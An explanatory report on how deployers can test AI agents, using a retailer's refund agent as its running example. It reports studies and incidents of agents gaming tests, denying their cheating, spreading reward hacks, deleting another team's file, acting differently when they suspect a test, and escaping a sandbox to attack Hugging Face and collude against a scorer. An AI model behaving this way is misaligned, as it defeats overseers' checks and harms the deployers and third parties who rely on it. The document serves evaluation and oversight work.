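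Pass rates can hide a lot of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined the record of every attempt. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. In other passes, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from a file in the test system. Explicit rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more than they had without the instructions.

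These were hacking tasks, where looking for a way round a barrier is part of the job, so the rates are a poor guide to how agents handle refunds. But written instructions are a weak control in both settings.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a good check either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

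A better method is to add a shortcut to the test and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for programming and command-line tasks, because both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. The retailer's tester could add a "close without reply" function to the test copy, forbid its use, and search the log for calls to it, without having to judge the agent's intentions.

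Developers can't test the combination of tools and data that each company gives its agent. A model that refuses to reveal a home address in a developer's test may still reveal one when a retailer deploys it, because the retailer's order system returns two shoppers' records in one search.

The deployer also decides which agents share information, which can change how they behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Rejection did not stop the spread, since 34 percent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. On a new problem, 70 percent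 of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

If the retailer's agents can read notes on how earlier complaints ended, the retailer should therefore delete bad examples from the notes, because marking them "rejected" may not be enough. A developer that tested each agent alone would not see the problem.

### Cheating rates vary between models

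The best public comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) states that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file that another team was still using.

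The last column of the table applies the usual formula for rare failures, assuming that runs are independent and that the retailer's test causes failures as often as Gray Swan's scenarios do.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
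| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 20 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% | 17 to 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

A tester who sets a few traps will probably see Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat the same afternoon. The retailer would then know to check how the agent gets its results, and could remove the agent's access to risky functions. The tester would probably see no cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra in 50 runs, but the retailer would still need limits in its software and checks on live work.

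To save money, a vendor could switch its customers from a model at one end of this table to one at the other. Ordinary refund tests might not reveal the change, because an agent that cheats can still produce the expected record.

The differences near the top of the table are less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which most customers' questions about returns do not, so the 62.8 percent figure does not apply to the retailer's 2,000 weekly refund proposals.

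A model with a low cheating rate can still be less safe than others in other respects. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives Gray Swan's results for attacks that use hidden instructions. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with a 2.3 and 2.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the chance was 94.3 percent. A retailer whose agent both reads customers' attachments and works towards a target has to look at both results, because the first task requires resistance to such attacks and the second requires a low cheating rate.

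### When a model suspects a test

A test is a weaker guide to how a model behaves in live work if the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signals connected the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made.

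Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The models may have suspected a test in more transcripts than this, because lower scores can include suspicions that did not affect their choices.

cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The omission matters because even the direction is unclear. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of test transcripts, suspects a test in 43 percent, and never misbehaves when it does. Its rate in the remaining transcripts is then 2 / 0.57, or 3.5 percent. That would be a modest correction, but it assumes that the model recognises tempting scenarios no more often than dull ones. If it recognises nearly all the tempting ones, its live rate could be much higher. On the other hand, a model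 that takes more risks when it believes nothing real is at stake would behave better in live work than in tests.

Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report, among other limitations, that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

The retailer can't read the model's internals, but it has live conversations with real customers. It could take 200 of them, replay the same requests in its test copy and compare the agent's actions. If the agent breaks a rule more often with real customers, the retailer should trust its test scores less. It would need to use the same model in the live and test versions, and repeat the runs. The replay must also look realistic, because a shop whose only customers are "Test User 1" and "Test User 2" may be easy to recognise as a test.

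### How much access an auditor needs

Outside auditors could fill some of the gap between developers and deployers if developers let them see enough. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a system and read the replies. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the signals inside it as it runs. Auditors can also be given outside-the-box access, which covers information about the system's history, such as training data, design documents and the developer's own test results.

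Casper and colleagues mainly argue that an auditor who can only ask a model questions may miss failures that nobody thought to provoke. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which small changes to a request are most likely to break a safeguard, and can train a copy of the model further to see whether it has an ability it seems to lack but is refusing to use it. Access to documents helps the auditor choose what to test. Casper and colleagues accept that this access could lead to leaks of valuable or dangerous information, and suggest secure sites, restricted software connections and legal agreements to reduce the risk. They also want auditors to disclose how much access they had.

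*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, works with any type of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more.

Black-box access to the complete agent, together with its logs, suits most of the retailer's questions. Studying the model's weights would not show whether the agent applies the 30-day limit. Internal access is much more valuable for questions such as whether the model changes its behaviour under test, since Anthropic could not have found its 43 percent figure from replies alone.

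A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can inspect the weights, but few retailers employ anyone who could interpret them. The open-weight models also cheated more often than the leading closed ones in Gray Swan's results.

Outside evaluators have often had limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess only the evidence that Anthropic had written down. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

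Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, although Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

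A separate arrangement with the consultancy Accenture could bring more knowledge about deployers into these evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture helps businesses deploy AI and will use that experience when it tests models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture might think to test a model with a messy order database, something a specialist in biological weapons would not think to do. But Accenture earns money when businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason not to alarm them.

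The main objection is that the developer pays the evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment, in which a central fund paid the pollution auditors, supports this. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture. There are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

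### What developers and deployers tell each other

Developers mostly inform deployers through system cards. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind. At two minutes a page, the retailer's tester would need more than ten hours to read it. The card has no test of refunds under the retailer's policy, but its results on prompt injection and honesty would help the tester decide which test cases to write first.

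A developer can correct a system card after a company has read it. Anthropic corrected several errors in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publishing it. The first version said that the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max effort", but the correct setting was "high effort". A company that had copied the setting from the first version would have chosen the wrong one. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were. It did not test the models.

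Notices of changes to a model's availability are more urgent. A US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release. A retailer that had just moved its agent to Fable 5 would have needed another model immediately, ideally one it had already tested. If the retailer buys its agent from a vendor, the developer's notice may reach only the vendor.

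News of an incident can come late or from someone other than the agents' developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. Developers' monitoring of their agents sometimes fails, as monitoring by the companies that deploy agents does.

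Developers sometimes revise their conclusions after such events. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low after disclosures of incidents. The retailer can't tell from that change whether to lower its refund limit.

Less information seems to travel from companies back to developers. If a shopper complains to a retailer about a refused refund, the retailer may complain to its vendor, and the vendor may correct an instruction without telling the model's developer. This is often reasonable, because the cause may be an old policy page rather than the model. But if 50 retailers each find that the same model denies refunds it has just proposed, each may assume the fault is in its own system, and the developer may never learn that the problem is widespread.

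### Shared tests and incident reports

Shared tests would let developers, vendors and deployers compare results. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the company's tracker will make developers compete on safety as well as ability. The company also wants businesses to use the tracker when choosing a model. Developers already use some of Gray Swan's tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the company's test for prompt injection.

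Outside testers can also produce far more attacks than a company could. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models in 12 days. Of those attempts, 2.8 percent succeeded. The retailer's agent would take more than five years to handle that many conversations.

If a shared test's cases are public, they may end up in training data, and a model could do well because it was trained on the answers. Gray Swan keeps its cases private for that reason, but outsiders then can't check whether the cases are fair. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. By contrast, Efroni released all his test environments and the agents' records so that others can repeat the work.

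No shared test will contain every retailer's policy. A retailer could sensibly use the shared results to choose a model and decide which dangers need the most attention. It would then spend its own time on testing its returns policy, permissions and order system, because nobody else can write those tests.

Incident reports could reveal failures that neither the company nor the developer thought to test for, but the reporting duty in Article 26 of the EU AI Act probably won't apply to the retailer's service agent. Anthropic suggests that evaluators working inside developers could report incidents publicly. That would help with incidents at the developer, but not with a wrong refund at a retailer.

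Users already report some failures without a formal system. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of agent misbehaviour from public posts. A language model rated 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. It also sorted the reports into types, which could overlap, and classed 622 as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access.

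According to the project, nobody has verified these events. Its published reports come from programmers' sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, so it would probably miss a shopper who got the wrong advice about a coat. The reports also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. A popular model could collect more complaints than a worse one that few people use.

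Reports from deployers would be more useful if they included the model version, the agent's instructions, the log of its tool calls and the result the company expected. The developer could then repeat the case and see whether the model, the vendor's software or the retailer's data had caused the failure. Companies have good reasons to hesitate to share this information, since the logs may contain customers' addresses and a written account of an error can help someone sue. A retailer could replace the personal details with those of an invented customer, but it would have to check that the agent still fails before sending the report.
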